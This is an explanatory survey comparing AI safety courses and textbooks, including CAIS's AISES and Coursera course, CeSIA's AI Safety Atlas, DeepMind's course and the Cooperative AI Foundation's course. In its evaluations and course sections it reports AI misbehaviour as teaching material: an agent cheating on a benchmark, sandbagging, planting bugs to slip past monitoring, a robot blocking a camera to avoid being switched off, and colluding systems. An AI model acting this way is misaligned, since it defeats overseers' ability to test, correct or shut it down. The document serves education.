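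These cohorts required far fewer hours than ML Safety Scholars and came with a much smaller stipend, but CAIS expected students to know machine learning already. It no longer taught the subject from scratch, which had taken up half of the 2022 timetable, and this left more room for safety. Undergraduates like those who joined in 2022 would now have to learn the basics elsewhere first, without pay or a teaching assistant.

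### Teaching without the mathematics

In 2024 CAIS designed AISES, the course based on Hendrycks's textbook, for students and professionals with no technical background. It scheduled the first round for July to October, and planned nine weeks of readings, lecture videos and small-group discussions with facilitators, followed by four weeks for a personal project. The course was free and took around five hours a week, so that people could fit it around a job or a degree.

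That comes to about 65 hours over 13 weeks. An ML Safety Scholar who put in 30 hours a week for ten weeks would have spent 300 hours, while BlueDot Impact's AGI Strategy course takes 25. The reading could still be heavy, because a participant who wanted to finish the whole 500-page textbook during the discussion weeks would have to read about 55 pages a week, as well as watch the videos and attend the discussion.

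CAIS kept most of the format that BlueDot's founders had developed in Cambridge but changed the readings. It also gave its discussion groups the facilitators that Woodside had wanted in 2022.

At the planned pace, participants had roughly 20 hours for their projects. The Center for AI Safety's *Featured Projects* lists the best ones from two cohorts in 2025, on subjects as varied as the textbook's. The spring winners included Devina Jain, who produced a rubric for deciding how much to trust language models' benchmark scores, and Alexander Golubski, who considered China's prospects for centralising its computing power by 2030. Sachit Malik won that summer with "AgentGraph", a method for detecting attacks that hijack the flow of control in a system of several AI agents.

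The other summer winner, Marshall Jiang, studied how Gauss-Newton, a mathematical method for fitting models to data, behaves under adversarial attack. Nobody learns to do that in nine weeks of non-technical discussion, so Jiang and Malik must have brought most of their technical skill with them. The course therefore drew some people who could have coped with a harder one. It may have served them mainly as an introduction to the problems and a reason to finish a piece of work. CAIS picked these projects as the best, so they are a poor guide to what a typical participant produced.

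In June 2025, a year after the launch, Smith reported a total of more than 500 students, about five times the number CAIS admitted to ML Safety Scholars. Smith does not say how many of them finished, so comparing that total with the 63 graduates would be misleading. By then, CAIS was also offering lecture slides to other teachers, so the course could spread without CAIS finding more facilitators.

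CAIS also began to recruit by profession. The message to political scientists was sent on 3 October 2025, a month before their cohort started. In it, Edson argued that the economic and military uses of AI could upset the balance of power and threaten peace, and that people in these fields were well placed to help shape international norms. The message does not mention extinction or AI systems escaping human control, although the textbook's first chapter covers both. A political scientist could sign up out of concern about war between states and encounter the more contentious claims later, much as ML researchers did in the earlier course.

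Edson's invitation gave people only a week to apply, so academics who had already arranged their autumn teaching would have found it hard to add five hours a week. The cohort also ran through the Christmas holidays. The number of political scientists who joined is unknown.

### From cohorts to Coursera

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) announced the Coursera course, Introduction to AI Safety, in *AISN #83*, the CAIS newsletter of 13 October. Hendrycks shortened and updated the textbook's material for it. The first of the course's three modules covers what AI can do today and what is driving progress, the second covers the major risks, and the third covers strategies for governing AI.

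The textbook's examples were ageing and an update was overdue, but the cuts are harder to judge. The three modules correspond most closely to the book's first two chapters and its last. None is specifically about safety engineering, complex systems or machine ethics, though ideas from those chapters may appear in the modules on risk and governance. If they don't, the short course leaves out much of what distinguishes the book from other introductions. Hendrycks does not state how many hours the course takes or how many people have enrolled, though enrolment after less than two months would be a poor measure of its success.

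Each additional student on Coursera costs CAIS almost nothing, whereas each ML Safety Scholar in 2022 needed a stipend and hours of a teaching assistant's time. But Coursera students again face the difficulty of studying alone, which Woodside had set out to solve. Four in ten of the 2022 students did not finish, even with teaching assistants and $4,500 at stake, though the Coursera course is short and asks much less of its students.

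CAIS has probably paused or ended its own facilitated AISES cohorts. Its website still had a link for joining the course in May 2026, three months after the last cohort with known dates had finished. By late November, Hendrycks's introduction to the site recommended the Coursera course and did not mention a live group. CAIS does not appear to have announced that the cohorts are over, so another could still follow. Anyone who wants to discuss the textbook will probably have to find a local group that teaches from it, or start one with the slides that CAIS provides.

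## What does the AI Safety Atlas teach, and how is it made?

CeSIA's AI Safety Atlas has nine chapters. About half are on technical subjects that Hendrycks covers only briefly, such as testing models and studying their internal workings.

The Atlas began as a university course, the Turing Seminar. Charbel-Raphael Segerie, now the executive director of CeSIA, had taught it three times by 2024 at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, two selective schools in and near Paris. The seminar carries credit, and about 100 master's students in machine learning took it in a year. CeSIA lists one version as seven two-hour sessions and a project. Segerie based the original syllabus loosely on AISF, according to the team's first funding proposal on Manifund.

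Markov Grey, the book's main author, joined five AISF cohorts as a participant or facilitator. During the first, in 2022, Grey wrote a one-page summary of every reading for people who had fallen behind. The summaries spread to other groups and became one of the starting points for the textbook. Grey and Segerie also wanted to settle the field's vocabulary, because their students came across "specification gaming", "reward misspecification", "reward hacking" and "proxy gaming" in different readings and couldn't tell how much the terms overlapped.

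The two worked for seven or eight months without funding and tested drafts on students. Jeanne Salle, who had also taught the seminar, and Charles Martinet, CeSIA's head of policy, contributed chapters. The project's advisers are Vincent Corruble, a professor at Sorbonne University, and Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic.

### Nine chapters in sequence

*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) explains how each chapter prepares readers for later ones. The reading times and dates in this table come from a web edition that CeSIA hosts on GitHub. The table gives neither for governance, for which the team has shared a working draft.

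| Chapter | Main question | What it takes from earlier chapters | Core reading time | Last updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Capabilities | Why might AI keep improving? | – | 94 min | Nov 2024 |
| 2. Risks | What could go wrong? | Trends in capabilities | 122 min | Nov 2024 |
| 3. Strategies | What could reduce the risks? | The three categories of risk | 62 min | May 2024 |
| 4. Governance | How can institutions guide AI? | Dangerous capabilities, overview of strategies | – | – |
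| 5. Evaluations | How can anyone tell whether a system is safe? | Dangerous capabilities, rules that depend on test results | 132 min | Jan 2025 |
| 6. Specification | Why is it hard to tell AI what we want? | Specification gaming, from the risks chapter | 59 min | Dec 2023 |
| 7. Generalization | Why might AI learn the wrong goal? | Limits of specification, capability and propensity | 35 min | Dec 2023 |
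| 8. Scalable oversight | How can people supervise work they can't judge? | Limits of human feedback | 85 min | Jul 2024 |
| 9. Interpretability | What is happening inside a model? | Deception and wrongly learned goals | 56 min | Nov 2024 |

In *Chapter 01*, Grey and Segerie describe how AI improves as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They prefer to measure progress on continuous scales rather than ask whether an AI is "general" yet. All the later chapters depend on this one, because many of the dangers in chapter 2 would never arise if progress were about to stop.

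Segerie wrote the strategies chapter partly because alignment research seemed to have had no major breakthrough in the previous year. In *AI Safety Strategies Landscape*, a public draft of the chapter, Segerie says that alignment is only one class of strategy and that many others are important and neglected. The chapter therefore presents strategies for each category of risk, such as monitored access to models for misuse, technical research for misalignment, and a better safety culture for systemic risks. It is a quick survey, and Segerie admits in *Chapter 03* that it "only scratches the surface".

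The governance chapter shows most clearly why the order of the chapters matters. In *Chapter 4*, Martinet, Grey and Cizem look for a part of AI development that governments can measure and control, and that makes a real difference to what AI can do. They think computing power qualifies. Large data centres leave physical traces, and a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips: Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC manufactures them, and ASML builds the machines TSMC needs. But restricting chips makes people safer only if dangerous abilities require a lot of computing power, and the argument relies on the first two chapters for that claim.

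Each of the last four chapters leads to the next. Suppose a company wants an AI system to write accurate summaries of scientific papers. It pays people to rate the summaries, and the system learns to write ones that sound accurate, because those get high ratings. The company has specified the wrong goal. It then hires experts who score accuracy correctly, but every paper they use is sound. The system learns to repeat each paper's conclusions, and it keeps doing so when it meets a bad paper. The generalization chapter covers this second problem, in which the scores are right but the system still learns the wrong goal.

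Eventually the papers become too difficult even for the experts. The chapter on scalable oversight covers ways around this, such as splitting a task into parts that people can check, or having two AI systems argue in front of a judge. The interpretability chapter discusses whether researchers could instead look inside the system for signs that it "knows" a claim is false. Grey and colleagues say current methods have significant limitations.

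The team has changed the book's order since the first proposal, which put evaluations and governance last, after a chapter on agent foundations, which covers theoretical questions about what agents are and how they should make decisions. Governance is now fourth, so people interested mainly in policy can stop there and still have followed a complete argument. Agent foundations is no longer in the book. The drawback is that some ideas now appear before they are explained. For example, the evaluations chapter refers to sparse autoencoders, a tool for finding recognisable concepts inside a model, four chapters before the one on interpretability.

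The later chapters are also more demanding. In *Interpretability*, Salle and Segerie recommend that readers be familiar with two common types of neural network, transformers and convolutional networks, before starting. They provide videos for those who aren't and mark the more technical explanations as optional.

The eight reading times add up to 10 hours and 45 minutes. The team describes the book as more than 600 pages long, so unless appendices account for much of that, a reader would have to cover nearly a page a minute, which is fast for a beginner. One of the team's complaints about AISF was that its advertised reading times were far too short.

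### Misuse, misalignment and systemic risks

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), the Atlas's revised second chapter, sorts risks by who or what is mainly responsible. In misuse, a person deliberately uses AI to do harm, and the system may work exactly as designed. Examples include biological weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. In misalignment, people mean well but the AI system pursues something they did not want. Systemic risks come from the way AI fits into an economy or a political system, and can arise even if no single AI system misbehaves. They include mass unemployment, power concentrated in a few hands, and people losing skills because they depend on AI.

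Grey and Segerie sorted risks by cause to show where someone could intervene. Suppose false news stories flood the internet before an election. If a political party ordered an AI system to write them, the remedy is to catch the culprits or block their access. If a news app's AI was told to maximise reading time and learned that false stories do this best, its developers need to change how they train it. If thousands of publishers each saved a little money on fact-checking by using AI, there is no culprit or faulty system, so the remedy has to be something like a common standard.

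Hendrycks also sorts risks by cause but uses different categories. Two of his four, AI races and organizational risks, are not categories in the Atlas. Grey and Segerie instead treat competitive pressure, accidents and corporate indifference as "risk amplifiers", which make every kind of risk more likely or more severe. This makes sense, since a rushed company may both release a model that helps terrorists and miss signs of misalignment. But students therefore reach the race between developers, Hendrycks's main worry, near the end of a long chapter. The Atlas does give slow social damage its own category, which suits readers who worry more about jobs or democracy than about a rogue AI.

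The categories overlap, as Grey and Segerie acknowledge. They cite an analysis of more than 1,600 documented AI risks, many of which don't fit neatly into one category. The chapter places autonomous weapons under misuse, but an army defending its country with them would not call that misuse. Two such armies could also stumble into a war neither wanted, which sounds more like a systemic risk.

The chapter also ranks risks by severity. Individual and local harms, such as a car crash or a biased hiring system, are already happening. Catastrophic risks would affect roughly 10% of the world's population or more, but humanity could recover. Existential risks would allow no full recovery, either because everyone is dead or because, for example, a totalitarian regime cannot be removed. Grey and Segerie argue that prevention has to come first because nobody could learn from such a mistake.

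The Atlas does not apply its 10% threshold for a catastrophe consistently. Ten per cent of the world is about 800 million people, yet one of its examples is a cyberattack that cripples one nation's financial system. That could directly affect so many people only in India or China. The threshold is also based on people affected, not killed, so a severe global recession might qualify alongside a nuclear war.

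In the older GitHub edition, *Chapter 02* by Grey and Segerie distinguishes only catastrophic and existential risks. Adding the lowest level later was useful because it connects the chapter to harms readers can already see.

Alejandro Acelas, who planned to use the chapter in a bootcamp, praised a talk based on it but thought it overstated two results in biology. The speaker said that language models had taken students through the whole process of ordering a deadly pathogen, but didn't mention that the plans contained critical errors. The speaker also described an experiment in which students managed to order the 1918 flu virus. In a comment on Manifund, Acelas pointed out that a leading expert had advised the students on how to evade the screening of DNA orders, and that someone would still have had to assemble the fragments in a laboratory. His criticisms concern the talk, not the written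 chapter, but many students will first learn about the evidence from such talks.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The evaluations chapter is the longest by reading time. The team also published it separately as a literature review, *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). Its most basic distinction is between capability, what a model can do, and propensity, what it tends to do. Its example is a model that can write malicious code when told to but never does so otherwise. A test of the model's coding ability would reveal nothing about its everyday behaviour, and vice versa.

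The two tests need opposite methods. Testers find out whether the model can write malicious code by trying as hard as possible to make it succeed. They improve the prompt, give the model tools, train it further, or run it many times and keep the best attempt. They find out whether it tends to write such code by giving it ordinary work and observing what it does.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model succeeds at 30 out of 50 hacking tasks when given enough help, but inserts no malicious code in 1,000 ordinary programming jobs. The first result matters most to someone worried about criminals getting hold of the model, while the second matters to a company that wants to use it on its own software. But even with no cases in 1,000 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, or 300 cases in 100,000 jobs.

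Some familiar measures mix capability with propensity. To give a truthful answer, for example, a model usually has to know the answer and report it honestly. A model that knows the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and reports what it knows 90% of the time would give 54 true answers. A newer model that knows 80 answers but reports them only 75% of the time would give 60, so it would score higher on truthfulness despite being less honest. Grey and Segerie make the general point in a footnote, but it deserves more prominence because a company could easily present the higher score as progress on safety.

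A model's tendencies can also spoil a test of its abilities. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks from the testing organisation METR, an agent built on OpenAI's o1 model cheated on a task. Testers learned something about how the agent behaves, but not whether it had the skill to solve the task. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. Partly for this reason, testers can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but never that it lacks one.

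Grey and Segerie therefore add a third property, control. Testers assume that the model is as capable as they can make it and is actively trying to get around its safeguards, and they check whether the safeguards hold. The safeguards might hold because the company's monitoring catches the model planting several harmless-looking bugs that together open a security hole, or because the model isn't clever enough to try. In 2025 Grey and Segerie thought that models still lacked the ability to carry out this kind of attack. A company relying on that inability, rather than on its monitoring, would have to check again with every new model.

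Parts of the chapter are already out of date. It opens with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which OpenAI's o3 model had scored 25.2%, only months after experts predicted that AI would take years to solve them. By September 2026 models had reached 94%, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). This supports the chapter's argument that benchmarks quickly become obsolete, but students who take its figures as current will badly underestimate today's models.

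### How it compares with the CAIS textbook

The Atlas team compared both books in two funding proposals and called them complementary. In the first, it said that Hendrycks devotes only one chapter to safety within a single AI system, and that the chapter is mostly about risks and does not go far into proposed solutions.

The second comparison, in the 2025 appeal on Manifund, goes through subjects chapter by chapter. The team credits Hendrycks's CAIS book with a very good foundation in safety engineering, complex systems and collective action. But it says the book covers evaluations, monitoring and interpretability in one subsection, and alignment and robustness in another, while the Atlas has whole chapters on such subjects.

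This is broadly right about depth but imprecise about details. The contents list of the Center for AI Safety's *Print edition* shows separate sections on monitoring, robustness and alignment. The Atlas has full chapters on evaluations and interpretability, but none on monitoring or robustness.

| Subject | AI Safety Atlas | CAIS textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | A full chapter, about 75 pages in the 2025 version | No chapter of its own |
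| Interpretability | A full chapter | About five pages on approaches to transparency |
| Alignment | Three chapters: specification, generalization and scalable oversight | One section, with about two pages on controlling AI systems |
| Safety engineering | No chapter; accidents appear among the risk amplifiers | A full chapter |
| Collective action | About three pages in the 2025 risks chapter | A full chapter of 84 pages |
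| Machine ethics | No chapter | A full chapter of 79 pages |
| Governance | A full chapter | A full chapter |

The Atlas teaches several ways to supervise a powerful model but gives readers little practice in the game theory that explains why companies might not use them. The team has considered adding a chapter on systems theory, which would narrow this gap.

### How the team writes and revises it

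The authors draft in Google Docs, where anyone they invite can comment on individual lines. Software then turns the draft into a web page and a printable version. The book is open source, so other teachers can adapt it without asking permission. CeSIA also provides guides for discussion leaders. Camille Berger, who helped lead the Turing Seminar while the book was in development, said the guide "did most of the heavy-lifting".

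Grey and Segerie planned the text in layers for people short of time. Each chapter would have a one-page summary and each section a one-paragraph summary, with algorithms and proofs in appendices. The published chapters follow this plan fairly closely. For instance, the introduction to *Safety by Measurement* is about two pages long and has a paragraph on most sections.

Students rate each chapter on its writing and on how well they think they understood it. By early 2025 the newer chapters averaged 4.2 out of 5 and the older ones 3.7. The team was aiming for 4.5 on understanding and on how likely students were to recommend the book. It attributes the improvement to experience and better methods, which is plausible, but it does not say how many students gave ratings. Differences in how hard the subjects are could also affect the scores, and students' ratings of their own understanding may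 not match how they would do on a test.

One new method is an AI-assisted literature review, which searches hundreds of papers, blog posts, podcast transcripts and other courses at once. When the team reported the ratings, it had used this method only for the evaluations chapter and parts of the risks chapter. Students had complained that early chapters did not connect ideas well enough, and the team could no longer keep up with new research by hand. One student liked the many real examples in the newer material and their citations.

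The team's experience with AI-generated audio suggests why people still need to check the results. The team used Google's NotebookLM to turn chapters into podcasts, then published lists of the mistakes. Grey and Segerie's *Chapter 06* notes that the podcast presents a hypothetical cleaning robot as a real experiment, and that there is "a lot of AI slop at the end". Their *Chapter 08* says that the podcast, among other problems, explains a method for testing oversight "extremely poorly". The list in their *Chapter 05* includes the podcast's mistaken description of sandbagging as something developers build in. Publishing the lists was honest, but students who only listen to the podcasts won't see them.

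The team estimates that revising each section takes at least 20 hours. A chapter has three to five sections, so updating all nine chapters would take at least 540 to 900 hours, or about 15 to 26 weeks of full-time work for one person. The generalization chapter is one that needs revision. Grey, in *Chapter 07*, dates the chapter's last update to December 2023, and the team said in 2025 that it drew mainly on a few papers from DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit.

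However, the GitHub edition is not always the latest version. Its risks chapter is ten months older than *The AI Risk Spectrum*, so the main site may have newer versions of other chapters too. Civic Tech Field Guide's online directory entry, *AI Safety Atlas* (2025), still marked the project as active in July 2026. This suggests that the project continues but gives little indication of how recently anyone has revised the text.

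### Money, and what could go wrong

Ryan Kidd, one of the people who distribute money for Manifund, paid the minimum the team needed to start six months of full-time work. Kidd thought Hendrycks's textbook was a great introduction but saw room for a deeper guide to current technical research, and did not see why BlueDot and CAIS should be the only providers. Kidd also had reservations, did not know Grey or Corruble well, and advised the team to find editors with experience in strategy and governance. Kidd expected Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, to turn the project down, but it also helped fund those first six months.

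By early 2025 the project had one full-time member, Grey, who handled everything from writing to the website. The team asked for more money and offered donors four options.

| Amount | Period | Main work it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| €47,000 | 6 months | One full-time person, updates to four chapters, at least one pilot video |
| €94,000 | 12 months | Updates to all nine chapters, a new chapter on cooperative AI, at least four videos |
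| €134,000 | 12 months | The above, plus a chapter on cybersecurity, contractors, a Chinese translation and one course with paid facilitators |
| €183,000 | 12 months | The above, plus a chapter on agent foundations, more translations and further paid courses |

The appeal lists four ways the project could fail. The field might move faster than the team can revise the text. Text might be the wrong medium for many learners, in which case the team would shift towards whatever format students used most. A clumsy website might drive people away before they read anything. The team might also attempt too much and do all of it badly.

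The first danger is the most serious, as the FrontierMath example shows, and the team was relying on AI tools to deal with it. If the tools proved inadequate, the team expected either to cover much less or to need money for more researchers and editors. The fourth danger is apparent in the appeal, where the team proposes videos, audio, translations, new chapters and courses for a project with one full-time worker.

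### Who uses it

In early 2025 the team said more than 400 students had used the Atlas within six months. ML4Good, which runs intensive AI safety bootcamps in several countries, accounted for 250 students a year, and the two ENS campuses for about 100. AI Safety Collab had about 80, and a student group at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver had 30 to 50. By January 2026, CeSIA's *Impact* put the total at more than 1,000 students reached directly. Most of the growth seems to have come from AI Safety Collab, for which CeSIA reports more than 300 students in the second quarter of 2025.

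CeSIA also projects 7,300 independent readers a year, based on its website traffic, and projects that AI Safety Collab would grow to more than 1,000 students.

On its courses page, CeSIA describes a record AI Safety Collab cohort of 236 participants from more than 30 countries, fewer than the 300 given on the other page. One figure may count everyone admitted and the other only those who took part, but CeSIA does not explain the difference. The courses page also lists several local groups separately, although they ran their courses as part of AI Safety Collab, so the list of past courses makes the number of independent adopters look larger than it is.

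CeSIA says that adoption has been "organic", with course organisers choosing the book on its merits, but this is only partly true of the largest early users. Segerie taught the ENS course that the book is based on, and had taught at six ML4Good bootcamps before the first grant. Those two programmes accounted for about 350 of the 460 to 480 students a year in the team's early breakdown.

The UBC group is better evidence, since it is on another continent and chose the Atlas for a second course after trying it once. Its organiser, Josh Thorsteinson, called the book the best and most up-to-date introduction of its kind. But he is not fully independent of the book, because Grey and colleagues thank him in their acknowledgements. They also thank Maxime Riché, another person CeSIA quotes praising the book, for help with the evaluations chapter he recommends.

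## Which shorter or more specialised introductions can be taken online?

The Atlas estimates its reading time at nearly 11 hours, which assumes a brisk pace. Someone with one free evening can start with something much shorter, and someone who knows the basics can spend eight weeks on a single part of the field. None of the smaller discussion courses described here had announced a new round by December 2026, but their organisers have put most of the materials online, so people can study alone in the meantime.

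### For a first hour or two

Google DeepMind's 75-minute course consists of recorded talks about the alignment problems to expect as AI becomes more capable, plus two exercises. Rohin Shah wrote the first exercise in the *AGI safety course workbook*, and Victoria Krakovna wrote the second.

Shah begins with a simple program that predicts the consequences of every possible plan, scores them, and carries out the plan with the highest score. In the example, a robot's owners want it to push one box into a hole, and they have put up a security camera as a precaution. But the robot gets a point for every box it pushes in.

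If there are four boxes and whoever is watching the camera will switch the robot off after the first one falls, a robot that starts pushing right away will score 1. If it first uses a box to block the camera, it can push in the other three and score 3, so the program chooses that plan. Blocking the camera earns no points in itself, but it is an instrumental subgoal, something a system pursues because it helps with another goal. The problem comes from planning ahead with the wrong score, and Shah points out that the example involves no machine learning.

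Viewers then invent a case with an environment, a task and a misaligned goal that leads to a subgoal. Shah's suggested subgoals include staying switched on, gaining resources, and tricking people into thinking the system is helping them. The exercise is good practice in separating what a designer wants from what a system is scored on. It is weaker as evidence about real systems, because they cannot consider every possible plan or predict the results perfectly.

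In Krakovna's exercise, viewers diagnose four real failures by asking whether the training data were wrong and whether the system was competently pursuing some goal. If the system was competent, the failure is specification gaming when the data were wrong and goal misgeneralization when they were correct. If the system was incompetent, Krakovna calls the failure capability misgeneralization when the data were correct, but there is no category for when they were wrong.

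The most instructive case is InstructGPT, a language model that explained how to break into a neighbour's house, although OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless. If the people rating its answers had rewarded such instructions, the training data were wrong. If they hadn't, the model may have learned to be helpful at the expense of being harmless. Its answer would look the same either way, so viewers can choose "it depends". The workbook has no answer key, so people who take the course alone may never find out what they got wrong.

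The examples in the quiz date from 2018 to 2023, and neither exercise covers criminals who misuse AI or companies that race each other. The course comes from one company's alignment team, so it probably reflects that team's view of the field.

AISafety.info is more useful to someone with a particular question. The site, run by specialists and volunteers, has more than 300 articles on existential risk from AI and a chatbot called Stampy. Stampy searches a chosen set of articles and blog posts for passages relevant to a question, then uses a language model to summarise them with links to the sources. *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* recommends checking the sources because the chatbot sometimes makes things up. Checking them will catch an invented claim, but it won't reveal a good counterargument that the search missed or that isn't in the collection.

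Readers can help correct the articles by clicking an edit button, which opens the Google Doc behind each answer for anyone to comment on, according to AISafety.info's *Stampy's AI Safety Info soft launch*. The team was most interested in factual and logical errors, especially ones that are hard to spot. They also warned that some well-known introductions to the field are out of date, such as Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which has little on modern deep learning. The site is a good place to look up a term from another course, but newcomers have to decide for themselves what to read next.

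### A guided technical overview

MAIA's AI Safety Fundamentals is the closest of these courses to the 2021 Cambridge model, although it assigns no work outside the weekly meetings. Its summer 2026 curriculum starts with trends in AI capabilities, then spends a week on how developers specify the wrong goal and another on how a model can learn the wrong one. The fourth week covers threats, from bioterrorism to gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of what they do.

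The next two weeks cover possible remedies. One is about supervising models that may be untrustworthy or more capable than their supervisors. The other combines interpretability with evaluations. The seventh week covers law and policy, including liability for harm and US restrictions on chip exports to China. The last week covers research and careers.

The course covers a lot in eight meetings. The week on interpretability and evaluations has five subjects, each of which could fill a session, so participants will learn what the main methods are for but not how to use them. People who already know deep learning can go further with the lectures from CAIS's Introduction to ML Safety. Those who don't will need extra time for MAIA's self-paced introduction to neural networks, which is in addition to the eight weekly topics.

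MAIA revises the course quickly. In the spring 2026 curriculum, the same week covered tests of what models can do and what they tend to do. By summer, MAIA had replaced these with newer subjects, including evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Participants got more recent research but perhaps less of the groundwork, since the Atlas starts its chapter on evaluations with the difference between capability and propensity.

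The virtual edition ran in the summer, and MAIA has not announced another. *See all upcoming AI safety events and training programs* describes AISafety.com's list of recurring training programmes, which is probably the easiest place to look for new rounds of this and similar courses.

### When AI systems deal with each other

The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems can work well with each other and with people. Its facilitated course lasts eight weeks and takes 4.5 to 5.5 hours a week, including a 90-minute discussion led by someone who works in the field. According to the foundation's *Introduction to Cooperative AI*, past participants include an economics PhD student, a software engineer and a freelance journalist.

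| Week | Subject | Main ideas | Required study before the discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is cooperative AI? | Why aligning each system may not be enough | 1 h 35 min |
| 2 | Mixed motives | Interests that partly agree and partly conflict | 2 h |
| 3 | Large and complex systems | Feedback loops, networks, failures that spread | 3 h 45 min |
| 4 | Cooperative agents | Useful traits and how to train them | 4 h 30 min |
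| 5 | Cooperative infrastructure | Contracts, social norms, identity checks | 4 h 30 min |
| 6 | AI for human cooperation | Tax policy, public debate | 3 h 30 min |
| 7 | Back-fire risks | Threats, manipulation, collusion | 3 h 15 min |
| 8 | Prioritisation | Choosing research, finding work and funding | 4 h 15 min |

The study times add up to 27 hours and 20 minutes, and the discussions take another 12 hours. The average is about what the foundation advertises, but weeks four and five each take six hours, and someone who also did all the optional work in week four would need almost 11 hours that week.

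This course is about what happens when many AI systems interact, whereas most introductions concentrate on whether one system does what its developers or users want. Two systems can each do what their owners want and still end up in a damaging conflict. In the third week, students consider the "flash crash" of 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, and propose three measures that might have limited the damage.

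The Cooperative AI Foundation's *2 Mixed Motive Settings* discusses why developers might not simply build friendly, altruistic agents. It argues that customers will pay for agents that bargain hard and can't easily be exploited. Few people would choose an assistant that always put the common good ahead of their own interests. Students also read about an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop, and consider how the model would behave if the researchers trained it to do the job better.

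The same unit describes current language models as too accommodating to cause much harm of this kind. That description may already be out of date. In late 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation was promoting an article by its research strategist, Will Anderson, about recent safety incidents involving several AI agents.

### Teaching the other player a lesson

The fourth week introduces opponent shaping, which means choosing actions to influence what a learning opponent learns. In the example from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *4 Cooperative Agents*, two friends want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. If they go to the same concert, the one who prefers it gets 2 points and the other gets 1. If they split up, neither gets anything. The Bach lover learns by trial and error. The Stravinsky lover knows this and always chooses Stravinsky, so the Bach lover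 never gets a reward for choosing Bach and eventually chooses Stravinsky too.

To illustrate with invented numbers, taking turns over 100 concerts would give each friend 150 points. If the learner holds out for 10 concerts before giving in, the stubborn friend gets 180 points and the learner gets 90. The stubborn friend scores more than by taking turns as long as the learner holds out for fewer than 25 concerts. The foundation hopes agents could use opponent shaping to make others cooperate, even others whose design they can't control. But in its own example, the technique mainly helps one friend take advantage of the other.

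The following week is about changing the rules instead. In one optional puzzle in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *5 Cooperative Infrastructure*, three voters rank candidates A, B and C. A first place is worth 2 points and a second place 1, and alphabetical order settles ties. Students have to show that a voter can gain by lying. In one solution, the first voter ranks the candidates A, C, B and the second ranks them B, A, C. The third voter prefers B, then A, then C. If the third voter ranks them honestly, A and B get 4 points each and A wins the tie. If the third voter ranks them B, C, A instead, A gets only 3 points and B wins.

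Someone must also have the power to impose better rules and a reason to do so. Students discuss whether social media companies, which control their own platforms, use that power to promote cooperation. If nobody is in charge, agents could refuse to deal with known cheats, but they would first have to recognise them, which is one argument for giving AI agents verifiable identities.

The seventh week covers whether research in this field could do harm, a question that a field's own introduction rarely spends much time on. An agent that can make binding promises can also make binding threats, and one that understands people well can manipulate them. Cooperation itself can be bad, for instance if AI systems that should be checking each other collude. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *7 Back-fire Risks* includes a 45-minute exercise in which students go back through the earlier readings and look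 for research that might backfire.

In the final week, students spend an hour starting their own research agenda. They also learn about the foundation's grants and fellowships, so the course partly serves to recruit people into the field.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Introduction to Cooperative AI* leaves out most of what a general introduction covers. It has no unit on looking inside models or on terrorists using AI, and it says little about how a single model comes to have the wrong goals. An earlier version, which BlueDot hosted, had an optional background session on AI safety, ethics and governance, but the current *Appendix* is almost entirely about game theory and machine learning. The foundation expects "little prior knowledge", but it also wants participants to have some experience in beneficial AI and be comfortable reading academic papers. A complete newcomer would do better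 to take another course first.

The latest round ran from 6 July to 28 August 2026. The foundation was still active in November, but its home page listed no date for another round. The full curriculum, including the exercises, is open to anyone.

### Policy and theory

Deep Dive is for people who have finished an introductory course on AI governance and don't know where to go next. In *Introducing Deep Dive, a 201 AI policy course*, Kambar, Rafael A and ENAIS (2025) describe eight weekly sessions, each with two to four hours of reading, followed by three weeks for a project. They considered using an existing curriculum on AI regulation, but thought it would mainly suit lawyers in the United States and wanted a more global course.

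After an overview, the course spends four sessions on problems: controlling AI, disinformation and cybersecurity, damage to political institutions, and war. The last three sessions cover lessons from history, differences between countries' policies, and international coordination. Groups can add sessions on law, the economy, and arguments against regulating AI. It is odd that the session on arguments against regulation is optional, since anyone who works in policy will hear them often.

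Kambar and colleagues say a pilot group responded well and wrote insightful papers, but give no figures. ENAIS was inviting people to express interest in June 2025 and does not appear to have announced a cohort for late 2026. The curriculum was still on the *Self-study* list in May 2026. It should work reasonably well for a small group that can find its own discussion leader, because the designers encourage groups to adapt the sessions to their interests.

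Key Phenomena in AI Risk is a more theoretical course for people who might do conceptual research on alignment, particularly those with a background in philosophy, biology, or the cognitive or social sciences. The readings are about "misdirected optimization", in which a system is good at achieving a goal but the goal is wrong. Most technical courses go on to teach particular remedies, but this course's organisers try to stay neutral between them, so that people from other fields can think about the problem before they learn how AI researchers usually approach it.

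The course is less neutral about what the problem is than about how to solve it. Someone who thinks the main danger comes from careless companies or authoritarian governments will find that it starts from a different assumption. Because the course stays neutral about solutions, participants will need to learn about existing methods elsewhere.

*Announcing Key Phenomena in AI Risk facilitated reading* (2023) advertised the first round of the course, which lasted seven weeks in July and August 2023. *Announcing new round of Key Phenomena in AI Risk reading* (2023) advertised a free online round of eight weeks, with a 90-minute discussion and at least two hours of reading for each session. That round was due to end in January 2024, and no later one is known, so the live course has probably closed. The reading list is still available.

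### A Harvard course from home

CS 2881 is a graduate course taught at Harvard by Boaz Barak. Students need to be comfortable with proofs, probability and basic machine learning, and able to train a simple neural network in Python. Barak wrote in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) that only Harvard and MIT students could apply, but anyone can use most of the materials.

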